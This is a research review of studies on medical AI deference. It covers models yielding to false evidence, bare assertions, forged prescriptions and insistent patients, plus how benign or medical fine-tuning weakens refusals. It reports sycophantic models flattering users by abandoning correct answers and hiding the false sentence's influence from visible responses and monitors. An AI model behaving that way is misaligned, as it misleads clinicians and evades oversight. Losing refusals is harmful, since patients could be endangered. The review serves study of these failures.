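| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion was more effective than invented evidence in all three models, by 10 to 27 points. Random variation can't explain such large effects. Linzmayer and Elhadad repeatedly asked the DeepSeek model 444 questions that it had first answered correctly, without adding anything to them, and it got 20.5% of the repeats wrong. But it chose the wrong option being tested only 5.2% of the time, compared with 69.4% after invented evidence and 86.0% after a bare assertion.

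The effect of the assertion depended heavily on its stated source. When the answer was attributed to a clinical guideline, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often than with no added sentence. The increase was 53 points when no source was given and 4 points when the source was a patient. Assertions attributed to patients also had much less effect on the other two models.

Attributing a bare assertion to an authority added 18 points for GPT-5.4, although in MedMisBench the same model resisted statements from authorities slightly better than statements with no source. This may be because a model relies more on the source when it has no argument to assess. The comparison isn't exact, because each question had only one source and the three groups of questions differed.

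These results are hard to apply directly to clinical notes. "The correct answer is D" resembles an answer key, and a model that follows it may simply be taking a hint from whoever wrote the test. The nearest equivalent in a real note is probably a diagnosis in the problem list with no findings to support it, the kind of entry that copy-forward spreads. Linzmayer and Elhadad mention copied diagnoses as a reason for their study, but they leave testing their sentences in notes to future work.

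The same false evidence also led GPT-5.4 to abandon 36.1% of its correct answers on the full MedMisBench, but only 19.3% in Linzmayer and Elhadad's version, which used three of the five question sets and a different prompt. The false evidence in those three sets was no easier to resist than in the full benchmark, so the prompt is the more likely cause. Absolute acceptance rates from such tests are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital, and comparisons within one experiment are more informative.

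A reader often can't tell that a false sentence influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 1,153 questions with no stated source and checked whether each response mentioned the added sentence. The three models' visible responses failed to mention it in 10% to 54% of cases when it contained invented evidence, and in 73% to 93% when it was a bare assertion. Among the responses that didn't mention a bare assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted it. The models' written reasoning omitted the added sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases, but GPT-5.4 doesn't show users its reasoning.

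The researchers then asked a second model to identify the misled answers without seeing the added sentence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 78% of the misled ones when given gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% when given any model's visible response. The prompt used for these figures described the signs of a misled answer. The researchers had written that description using the same data, so the detection rates would probably be lower on new cases.

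They also tested when the false sentence began to influence the reasoning, using 40 examples in which the DeepSeek model adopted the false answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each chain of reasoning at regular intervals, removed the false sentence from the original question, and had the model finish each partial chain 30 times. If the model still reached the false answer, the influence must already have been present in the partial reasoning. With invented evidence, the model typically gave the false answer in about half of the completions once a third of the original reasoning was included. With a bare assertion, reaching that level took almost three-quarters of the reasoning. The invented evidence apparently changed how the model interpreted the case, while the assertion acted closer to the final choice. The experiment had no comparison with ordinary reasoning, in which models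 may also settle on an answer late.

### Unsupported diagnoses in hospital records

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) planted errors in real patient records from MIMIC-III and had models summarise them. These records are much messier than exam questions with one extra sentence. For each hospital admission, a language model rephrased a passage from one note and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as an open possibility. A second model, the reader, summarised the hospital course twice, once from the record with the planted diagnosis and once from a record with the same rephrased passage but without the diagnosis. The researchers counted the planted diagnosis as carried over if it appeared only in the first summary.

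The main reader, Gemma-4-26B, carried over into its summaries 24.6% of planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. Summaries that included a planted diagnosis almost always presented it as a possibility, and no reader stated it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of cases.

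Carrying over a planted diagnosis isn't clearly a mistake, because the prompt told the models to write only from the notes and to keep any expressions of doubt. The two models rated most accurate also carried over the most diagnoses, and the one rated least accurate carried over the fewest, so some of the variation may reflect how thorough the summaries were. Liu and colleagues had no plain-text condition, so their rates measure how far errors spread through records and can't show whether models trust notes more than plain text.

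The planted diagnoses weren't all errors either. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of them and judged only 14 to be unsupported. The researchers had chosen the diagnoses from billing codes, and a condition can appear in a note under another name. Seven of the 14 reached the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of diagnoses that the summaries included and omitted, so seven out of 14 isn't an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach summaries.

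The main reader was more likely to carry over longer insertions. When a different model wrote the planted text, it typically added five or six words instead of 16, and the main reader carried over only 10.2% of the related diagnoses. When both models' insertions were 7 to 12 words long, the rates were almost the same, at 13.5% and 14.3%. Length could also affect results on MedMisBench, since a sentence that states a rule in full may be harder to overlook than a passing detail.

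Summaries with a planted diagnosis scored about the same as those without one on the usual quality measures (accuracy, coverage and similarity to the clinician's own summary). A hospital that monitored only these scores could miss an unsupported diagnosis as it moved from one document to the next.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues filled up to half of each record with extra text. The model reading the records produced slightly worse output when that text was AI-written summaries of earlier notes than when it was copied human text. When a model reworded the copied text but kept its content, the output barely changed. This suggests that content mattered more than wording, at least for the quality of summaries. But both versions of the copied text still read like clinical notes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the same facts appeared in ordinary prose.

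### A forged prescription

An official-looking document can also make a model more careful. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested four models that can read images, using 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its diagnosis field.

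Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 89.6% of its correct answers with the forgery, up from 45.9% without it, when the user was insistent but claimed no expertise. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned fewer correct answers with the forgery under all three scripts. When the user cited specialists, for example, the share fell from 77.7% to 50.9%. Only four of the 12 combinations of model and script showed a statistically clear effect, one increase and three decreases. MedGemma-4B abandoned at least 97% of its correct answers in every condition, so the forgery had little room to raise that share.

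The models often rejected the prescription in words but then gave the prescription's answer anyway. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription while keeping the correct answer, and in 40% of them it later adopted the prescription's answer. The figure was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A test of whether models trust notes therefore has to check their final recommendations, because a model may express doubt about a note and still follow it.

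The forgery was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient, and a realistic one might have been more persuasive. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the image from that of the words. The user argued throughout, so the experiment measured sycophancy. Still, comparing the results with and without the document shows that adding a medical document to the same dispute can push two models in opposite directions.

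Ping and colleagues found a similar reversal in their text-only experiment, depending on when the evidence appeared. Citing several invented sources raised the rate at which models endorsed a false claim from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim was in the first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly. The models' written reasoning contained closer scrutiny of the invented sources in the second case. A model usually receives a clinical note before it has given any answer, which is closer to the first case.

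Their experiment also varied the user's stated profession while keeping the medical question and the false claim the same. When the claim came after a correct first answer, the models accepted it 9.01% of the time from physicians and 5.05% of the time from laypeople. When it was in the first message, the rates were 2.91% and 2.01%. All four rates are far below the switch rates in MedMisBench, perhaps because the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice.

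### What fine-tuning would have to add

The general-purpose models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all give a confident medical statement much more weight than a patient's claim, so models can prefer professional text without fine-tuning on clinical notes. This preference might come from pretraining on published medicine, where guidelines are right more often than patients' theories, but none of these experiments investigated its origin.

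If a general model already abandons most of its correct answers when an authority contradicts them, a before-and-after test of fine-tuning could detect only a small increase. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 94.1%, so further training could raise its rate by less than six percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 49.6%, so a test could detect a large change in either direction.

None of the experiments put the same false statement in both a clinical note and a plain paragraph, so it is unknown how much the note format itself makes even general models more likely to accept a false statement. It is also unknown whether training on notes increases this effect.

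## Are medically fine-tuned models more deferential than the models they came from?

Medical models defer to false claims more often than general ones, but much of that gap comes from which general models researchers compare them with. When researchers compare a medical model with the general model most closely related to it, the result depends on the model and the test. The most consistent finding is that MedGemma resists pressure from patients better than Gemma, the general model family it is based on. None of these studies tests whether medical training makes a model more likely to accept a false clinical note.

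### Why medical models look worse as a group

Accounts of Omar and colleagues' study agree that medical models did badly but differ on how consistently they did worse than general models. A *Lancet* comment reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center describes them as consistently worse. Science-Based Medicine reports that they often did worse, and Dennstädt reports that some did. MediPhi's 0% came from refusals, and the study couldn't show whether other models rejected false claims after checking them or out of general caution, as Science-Based Medicine points out.

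Model size could explain much of the gap. Smaller models generally accepted more false statements in that study, so a group of mostly small medical models would do poorly even if medical training had no effect. One of the worst results came from Gemma-3-4B, a small model that isn't medically fine-tuned.

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) conclude that medical fine-tuning makes models more sycophantic and inadvertently teaches them to defer to authoritative text over the image. They tested 16 models that can read images, using about 5,000 multiple-choice questions about medical scans and slides. Each model first answered without pressure. The researchers then repeated the questions it had got right, adding one of seven kinds of pressure, such as a rebuke from a senior expert, and counted how often the answer changed.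 The rate averaged 70.5% for the four medical models, 53.3% for general open models and 43.6% for commercial ones.

Their results for individual models give little support to that conclusion. The general open models differ more among themselves than they do from the medical models. The five from the Gemma and LLaVA families changed an average of 63.2% of their correct answers, and the four from the Qwen and Llama families changed about 42%. Two of the medical models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med, belong to the Gemma and LLaVA families. MedGemma-4B changed 67.8% of its correct answers, compared with 63.0% for Gemma3-4B, while LLaVA-Med changed 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for LLaVA-7B. Averaged over these two pairs, the medical models did worse by less than one percentage point, compared with a gap of 17 points between the averages for all the medical models and all the general ones.

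The other two medical models, MedDr and DentoBot, changed about 75% of their correct answers. A model guessing at random among four options would change its answers about as often, because its second guess would match its first only one time in four. MedDr's rate stayed between 74.3% and 76.1% whether the prompt cited a consultant, described an anxious family or questioned the quality of the image. That looks more like guessing than deference. The researchers compared each answer under pressure only with the model's first answer, so their rates don't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of asking twice.

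They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. Under pressure, models gave more weight to the words that applied the pressure and less to the image. This may well explain why image-reading models yield to pressure, but the models they name in this analysis, LLaVA and Qwen, are general-purpose, so the analysis can't show what medical training changes.

Text-only models pose the same difficulty. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested three medical models (OpenBioLLM, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama) and ten general ones in 15 languages. They wrote a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to each question and scored a model's response by how much closer it came to the second:

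score = similarity to the non-sycophantic answer − similarity to the sycophantic answer

In widely used languages such as English, the medical models scored from 0.017 to 0.033 and the general models from 0.008 to 0.060. All the scores are close to zero, so every model's responses were about equally similar to both answers. The smallest general model scored below all three medical models, and UltraMedical scored slightly above GPT-4o-mini, although Ghosh and colleagues report that the medical models scored lowest.

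The medical and general models differed much more clearly on a second test in CLINIC. Ghosh and colleagues told the models to say so when they were unsure, and measured how often they did this instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the medical models scored between 40% and 42%, and the general models between 71% and 95%. Size can't explain this result, because even a general model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71%. The medical models may be overconfident, or they may have become worse at following an instruction to abstain. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the models these three were built from, so it's unclear whether medical training caused either problem.

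### Medical models and their closest relatives

Comparing a medical model with a general model from the same family removes many of these differences. Besides Xu and colleagues, four teams have published results that allow this comparison, and two of them used images. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models a medical image and a wrong answer suggested by a patient, a medical student or a physician. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) challenged models' correct answers by citing a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or a professional guideline.

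The other two teams used text and simulated patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any new symptoms. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 written conversations in which a patient argues over five turns for something unsafe, such as treating an urgent symptom at home. Higher rates in the table are worse.

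| Study | Source of pressure | What the rate counts | Medical model | General relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Patients, students, physicians | User's wrong answer chosen | LLaVA-Med: 98.8% | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 55.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mixed | Correct answer changed | LLaVA-Med: 64.4% | LLaVA-7B: 67.6% |
| Aranya and Desai (radiology set) | Radiologists, guidelines | Correct answer changed | LLaVA-Med: 86.1% | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 99.4% |
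| Xu and colleagues | Mixed | Correct answer changed | MedGemma-4B: 67.8% | Gemma3-4B: 63.0% |
| Joy and Farhan | Patients | Unsafe agreement | MedGemma-4B: 46.2% | Gemma-3-4B: 67.9% |
| Joy and Farhan | Patients | Unsafe agreement | MedGemma-27B: 47.6% | Gemma-3-27B: 61.4% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Patients | Leading diagnosis changed | MedGemma-27B: 48.3% | Gemma-3-27B: 79.2% |

LLaVA-Med is much more deferential than a related model in one study, about as deferential in another and less deferential in a third. The results differ partly because the studies counted different questions. Yuan and colleagues counted every question, including those a model would have got wrong without a suggestion, while the other two studies counted only questions the model had first answered correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' study, LLaVA-Med answered only 32.8% correctly without a suggestion, compared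 with 43.5% for LLaVA-1.5, so it more often lacked the knowledge to reject a wrong answer.

Yuan and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Med's poor result mainly to its failure to follow task instructions, which they trace to low-quality medical training data. LLaVA-Med chose the suggested answer between 98.5% and 98.9% of the time for all nine kinds of prompt, while LLaVA-1.5's rate ranged from 47.9% to 67.3% and was highest for the prompt with an overconfident physician. LLaVA-Med's nearly constant rate fits their explanation, because a model that simply repeated whatever option the prompt mentioned would produce the same pattern.

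The same fault could look like firmness in Aranya and Desai's test, where a model that ignored the request to reconsider and repeated its first answer would count as resisting. LLaVA-Med may therefore be bad at responding to challenges in general, in which case we could learn little from either study about whom it trusts. MedDr's ranking also depends on the test. It had the lowest sycophancy rate of the four medical models in EchoBench, at 58.5%, and the highest of the four in Xu and colleagues' study.

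A difference between a medical model and the general model it came from may also appear with one set of prompts but not another. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) compared general image-reading models with their medical versions and found that medical fine-tuning brought little improvement. Minor variations in the prompt produced large changes in accuracy and in how often models refused to answer.

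The results for MedGemma under pressure from patients are more consistent, and suggest it is less easily misled than Gemma. Manoranjan and colleagues adapted 1,391 diagnostic cases into first-person accounts and had another language model play the patient. The clinician model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and the patient then argued for a different one. When the patient's belief was a plausible alternative, MedGemma-27B's accuracy on exam-style cases fell by 17.1 points and Gemma's by 31.9. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, MedGemma still put it at the top of its list in 26.2% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for Gemma.

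Manoranjan and colleagues also included a control that Xu and colleagues' protocol lacks, in which the patient asks a neutral question and disputes nothing. In this control, MedGemma abandoned only 1.9% of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently. It abandoned 26.7% when the patient disagreed without naming an alternative, and 31.4% when the patient named one, compared with 66.0% for Gemma. MedGemma therefore changed its diagnoses mostly in response to the patient's objection. The control matters for other models, because Mistral-7B abandoned 56.5% of its most confident diagnoses after a neutral question.

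Joy and Farhan's results point the same way, but part of MedGemma's advantage comes from vaguer answers. A language model classified each response as unsafe agreement, safe or ambiguous. In the smaller pair, MedGemma's rate of unsafe agreement was 21.7 percentage points lower, but its rate of safe answers was only 3.8 points higher. Ambiguous answers made up the other 17.9 points. In the larger pair, unsafe agreement was 13.8 points lower, and safe answers made up 7.8 of those points. An ambiguous answer doesn't endorse a dangerous plan, but it doesn't clearly warn the patient against it either. The advantage is also small over a whole conversation, since MedGemma-27B agreed to something unsafe at least once in 87.9% of conversations and Gemma-3-27B in 97.0%.

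In MedPRESS, the general model Llama-3.2-3B agreed with unsafe beliefs 42.8% of the time, less often than MedGemma-27B, which is about nine times its size. Comparing these two models would suggest that medical training does harm, but comparing MedGemma with Gemma suggests the opposite.

These pairs are better comparisons than group averages, but even they may not isolate the effect of medical training. Manoranjan and colleagues describe MedGemma and Gemma as sharing a base model, but they tested an instruction-tuned version of Gemma. If MedGemma started from the base model rather than that version, the two also differ in how they were trained to converse, which could easily affect how they respond to an insistent patient. Yuan and colleagues describe LLaVA-Med as fine-tuned from the LLaVA series but don't specify LLaVA-1.5-7B, so those two models may not be a matched pair either.

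### Resisting a patient and resisting a chart

A model that disagrees with a patient won't necessarily question the patient's chart. MedGemma may be firmer with patients because its added medical knowledge helps it recognize their mistaken beliefs, or because it lost some of Gemma's tendency to agree with users. A third possibility is that medical training taught it to give professional text more weight than what patients say. In that case, MedGemma would be less likely than Gemma to accept a patient's false claim but more likely to accept a false note.

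Nobody has tested this last explanation. It predicts that medical fine-tuning makes a model less likely to accept a false diagnosis from a patient and more likely to accept one from a progress note. If the model had only learned more medicine, it should accept fewer false diagnoses from both sources, at least when medical knowledge can expose the error. The MedMisBench results showed that general models already discount patients heavily, so medical training could strengthen an existing preference.

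Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough check because some of their prompts cited professionals and one described an anxious patient and family. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model changed.

| Pressure | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA-7B | MedGemma-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuke from a senior expert | 62.4% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| Senior consultant recommends a change | 60.6% | 64.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
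| Other experts disagree | 64.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| Patient and family are anxious | 62.4% | 66.2% | 68.7% | 63.0% |

In all three rows, both medical models gave way to professionals slightly less often than their general relatives did. Of these four prompts, only the anxious family made MedGemma give way more often. The results for professionals are the reverse of what the third explanation predicts, and they also count against Xu and colleagues' own view that medical training teaches deference to authority. But the differences are small, and the study had no neutral second question to compare them with. It also used only questions on which pressure had already changed some model's correct answer, and some of the questions make little sense, such as one that asks how a lesion is seen and offers "yes" and "2" among the options.

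EchoBench also varied who made the false suggestion. LLaVA-1.5 adopted about 60% of wrong answers from physicians and about 52% from patients, while LLaVA-Med adopted nearly all of them from both. The increase was larger for patients only because LLaVA-1.5's rate for them was lower to begin with. With LLaVA-Med's rates this close to 100%, the test can't detect whether it prefers either source.

MedGemma did very badly when Aranya and Desai cited professionals and guidelines. It kept its correct answer under pressure in 2.7%, 1.6% and 2.0% of trials on their three question sets. It never kept its answer when the prompt cited a guideline, even though its average confidence in its original answers was at least 85%. Judging by its results under patient pressure, MedGemma seems to resist patients but yield to medical authority, though Aranya and Desai didn't test Gemma, the model it came from.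 Two general models also did just as badly. Qwen3-VL never kept its answer under any kind of pressure, and LLaVA-1.5 did so less than 1% of the time. The test also used images, while the two studies of patient pressure used text.

Aranya and Desai suggest that instruction tuning is the cause. Across their six models, those less prone to hallucination tended to defer more, and they think stronger training to follow users produces both traits. The correlation was −0.53 when they treated each model on each question set as a separate result. When they averaged the results by model, it was −0.49 and not statistically significant, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak. If they are right, a medical model's conversational training could affect its deference more than the medical text does.

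The closest test of deference to records is *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models chest X-rays with clinical text, using 1,000 cases from a public hospital dataset, and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. They then swapped the text for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. No user argued with the models, so sycophancy toward a user can't explain the result.

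The models mostly followed the text. When MedGemma's text matched the X-ray, it was right 76% of the time, and when the text contradicted the X-ray, 28%. The table sets it beside four of the other models, all of which fell further:

| Model | Accuracy, matching text | Accuracy, contradicting text |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% |
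| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% |

There were only two possible answers, so every wrong X-ray reading in the second condition matched the text. MedGemma gave the wrong reading 72% of the time and GPT-5 82%. On this evidence, MedGemma defers to clinical text no more than leading general models do. Restrepo and colleagues didn't test Gemma, so medical training could still have made MedGemma more deferential than Gemma.

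Following the text was also a sensible strategy for these models. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray alone and 83% of the time from the text alone. If its errors on the two are independent, then in ordinary records the text is right in about 71% of disagreements:

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

The experiment therefore measures both how poorly models read X-rays and how much they trust records. A fairer test of uncritical trust would use evidence the model can read reliably, such as a laboratory value.

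Restrepo and colleagues also gave the models up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray. With all five, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 80%, while the newer MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 lost two points and LLaVA-1.5 lost 13. The two MedGemma versions' losses differed by ten points, so medical training evidently doesn't determine how well a model ignores irrelevant parts of a record.

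*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) put pressure on 20 models by attributing false claims to a clinical authority mentioned in the patient's record. This is closer to a false note than pressure from an insistent patient is. But the study can't show the effect of medical training either, because its unmodified medical and Gemma models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B, differ threefold in size, and it used only ten records.

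### What the medical models learned from

The hypothesis concerns training on clinical notes, but the medical models in these comparisons learned largely from other material, as far as the studies describe it. LLaVA-Med learned from figures in biomedical papers and their captions. Aranya and Desai describe MedGemma as a Gemma-based model fine-tuned on medical imaging data. That data may include the reports that accompany scans, but their description doesn't show how much of the training text was notes. Yuan and colleagues credit MedDr's better results to training on medical image classification datasets. MedVLM-R1, another medical model in Aranya and Desai's study, was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning.

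Captions, progress notes and image classification labels would probably affect trust in different ways. A caption from a published paper is paired with its image during training, so the model can learn to connect the words with visual evidence. A progress note often records things that appear nowhere else in the prompt, such as what the patient said, so the model can't check them. An image classification label teaches the model to name a disease and contains hardly any prose to trust. If LLaVA-Med turned out to be more deferential than its exact starting model, the finding would apply to captions and the instruction data that came with them.

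No study isolates how training on clinical notes affects a model's acceptance of false claims. The sycophancy comparisons all used medical models built by other developers, so the researchers had no control over the training material. None of these comparisons included hospital models trained on millions of notes, such as GatorTron and Lang1. Jeong and colleagues tested matched pairs after fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries, but they gave the models no false statements to accept or reject.

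## Does specialising a model weaken its safeguards?

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests even when nothing in the training data is harmful. Among medical models, the measured drop in refusals ranges from a few percentage points to nearly total. Much of this variation seems to come from how the training answers are written and which model the developers started from, rather than from the medical content. Refusing a dangerous request is different from doubting a clinical note, but researchers have measured refusals far more often, so refusals provide the strongest evidence on the side effects of fine-tuning.

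### The 2023 finding

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. They tested the models on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score the responses for harm from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst score on 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning, and on 91.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

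More surprisingly, ordinary data also weakened the safeguards. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst score on 31.8% of the requests. The 1.8% is only a rough baseline for this result, because the Alpaca test gave the model different standing instructions. But Qi and colleagues also found losses in Llama 2 and with other harmless datasets. A hospital or law firm could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, and without any warning sign in its data.

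### Forgetting, first words and the habit of answering

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes but did not test them. One was forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other was a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. If every training example contains a full answer, nothing in the data rewards a refusal, so the model may drift towards always answering.

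A later explanation is that safety training can be shallow, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines as mainly changing the probabilities of a response's first few tokens. The paper reports that making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal phrase was enough to make it about as safe as a model with safety training. Responses usually continue as they begin, whether with a refusal such as "I cannot" or with an answer. Fine-tuning may therefore only need to change the opening words to undo a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the concentration of safety training's effects in the first few tokens to the way models write, with each token having to fit the text before it.

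Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested the forgetting explanation on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. If a model had forgotten what makes a request harmful, its internal activity should look the same for harmful and harmless requests. The researchers trained a probe on each original model to tell the two apart, then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured

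retention = *d′* after fine-tuning ÷ *d′* before fine-tuning

where *d′* is the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores.

At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Retention fell slightly later, just before the model starts its answer, to a median of 0.38 in the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points and 0.87 in the others. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to have lower retention at that point (rank correlation −0.87).

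Some change at that point is normal, because fine-tuning teaches new answers and answers begin there. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for an unrelated property, request length. Its retention also fell, to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others, but the difference between the two groups was much smaller.

This is strong evidence that harmless fine-tuning doesn't make a model lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The model still represents a request as harmful, but more weakly at the point where a refusal would start. That fits both the account based on first words and the drift towards always answering, and the experiment can't separate the two. A probe also shows only what information a model's activity contains, not whether the model uses it.

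### Medical models and dangerous medical requests

Medicine is a hard case for safeguards because the same knowledge can be used to treat or harm a patient. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 medical requests that a model should refuse or redirect. The requests are split evenly across ten categories, such as overdose and covert poisoning, and about 40% have a professional framing. A language model judged whether each response contained any unsafe medical content, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200.

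Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the requests. UltraMedical, which Li, Sun and colleagues list as a medical fine-tune of that model, gave unsafe responses to 61.2%. The share of responses with concrete, usable instructions was 1.5% for the general model and 47.5% for UltraMedical.

The other medical models make this result harder to interpret. The table shows four of them and the starting model the researchers list for each.

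| Medical model | Listed starting model | Unsafe, starting model | Unsafe, medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, no instruction tuning | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, no instruction tuning | 59.7% | 23.9% |

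Only the first two started from a model that had already learned to refuse, and their results differ by 56 points. UltraMedical's result must therefore depend on something about its particular data or training, not just on medical fine-tuning in general. FuseChat, which was fine-tuned from the same Llama model on general conversations, gave unsafe responses to 4.5% of the requests, almost the same rate as the safer of the two medical models.

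UltraMedical's rate is also very close to the 59.7% for Llama-3.1-8B before any instruction tuning. Fine-tuning may have removed nearly all the safeguards Meta added to Llama. Alternatively, UltraMedical's developers may have started from the untuned version, which would have had few safeguards to lose. The starting model should be confirmed before anyone treats the 60-point rise as an effect of medical data.

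A second benchmark, *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found safety losses in two pairs of models. It tests models on 2,345 Japanese conversations in which a user begins with an innocent question and works up to an unethical request over three turns. The conversations cover 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Each response's score is the average of two language models' ratings, from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

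| Size | Qwen3 (general) | II-Medical (fine-tuned from Qwen3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Both models in each pair are the same size, so size can't explain the drop. The two scorers often disagreed about individual responses but ranked the 22 tested models almost identically, so the scoring is probably sound for comparing models. The study's main weakness is that both medical models come from the II-Medical series, so it in effect tested one approach at two sizes. As a group, the medical models also did poorly on the Japanese medical licensing exam. Weaker Japanese could account for some of the drop, although Liu, Li and colleagues report that the medical models' weaknesses persisted in English.

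The general models also had weak safeguards in this test. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. A developer who tested only single requests would miss most of the problem, whether or not the model had medical fine-tuning.

### The disagreement over UltraMedical and Aloe

A study of hospital robots seems to contradict MedHarm. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room by writing commands in JSON, a structured data format. Another language model judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

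The researchers paired 14 medical models with general counterparts. The medical model broke the principles less often in seven pairs. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

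Li, Sun and colleagues had reported the opposite for two of these families. They found UltraMedical far less safe and described Aloe as the only model whose safety improved with fine-tuning.

The disagreement over Aloe is mostly due to the choice of comparison model. In MedHarm, Aloe gave unsafe responses to 23.9% of requests, compared with 59.7% for a Llama model with no instruction tuning. Such a model has never learned to refuse, so almost any training as an assistant would make it safer. Aloe's developers also included safety examples in its training, which Li, Sun and colleagues credit for the improvement. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to only 1.6% of the requests, 22 points fewer than Aloe. The robot study probably used instruction-tuned models for comparison too, since an untuned model would struggle to write commands in the required format. If so, both studies find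 Aloe less safe than an ordinary assistant.

However, neither comparison isolates the effect of medical data. The difference between Aloe and the untuned model also includes the effect of Aloe's instruction tuning. Aloe and the instruction-tuned model were trained separately from the same base, one by Aloe's developers and the other by Meta, so Aloe never had Meta's safeguards and a difference between the two models doesn't show that it lost them.

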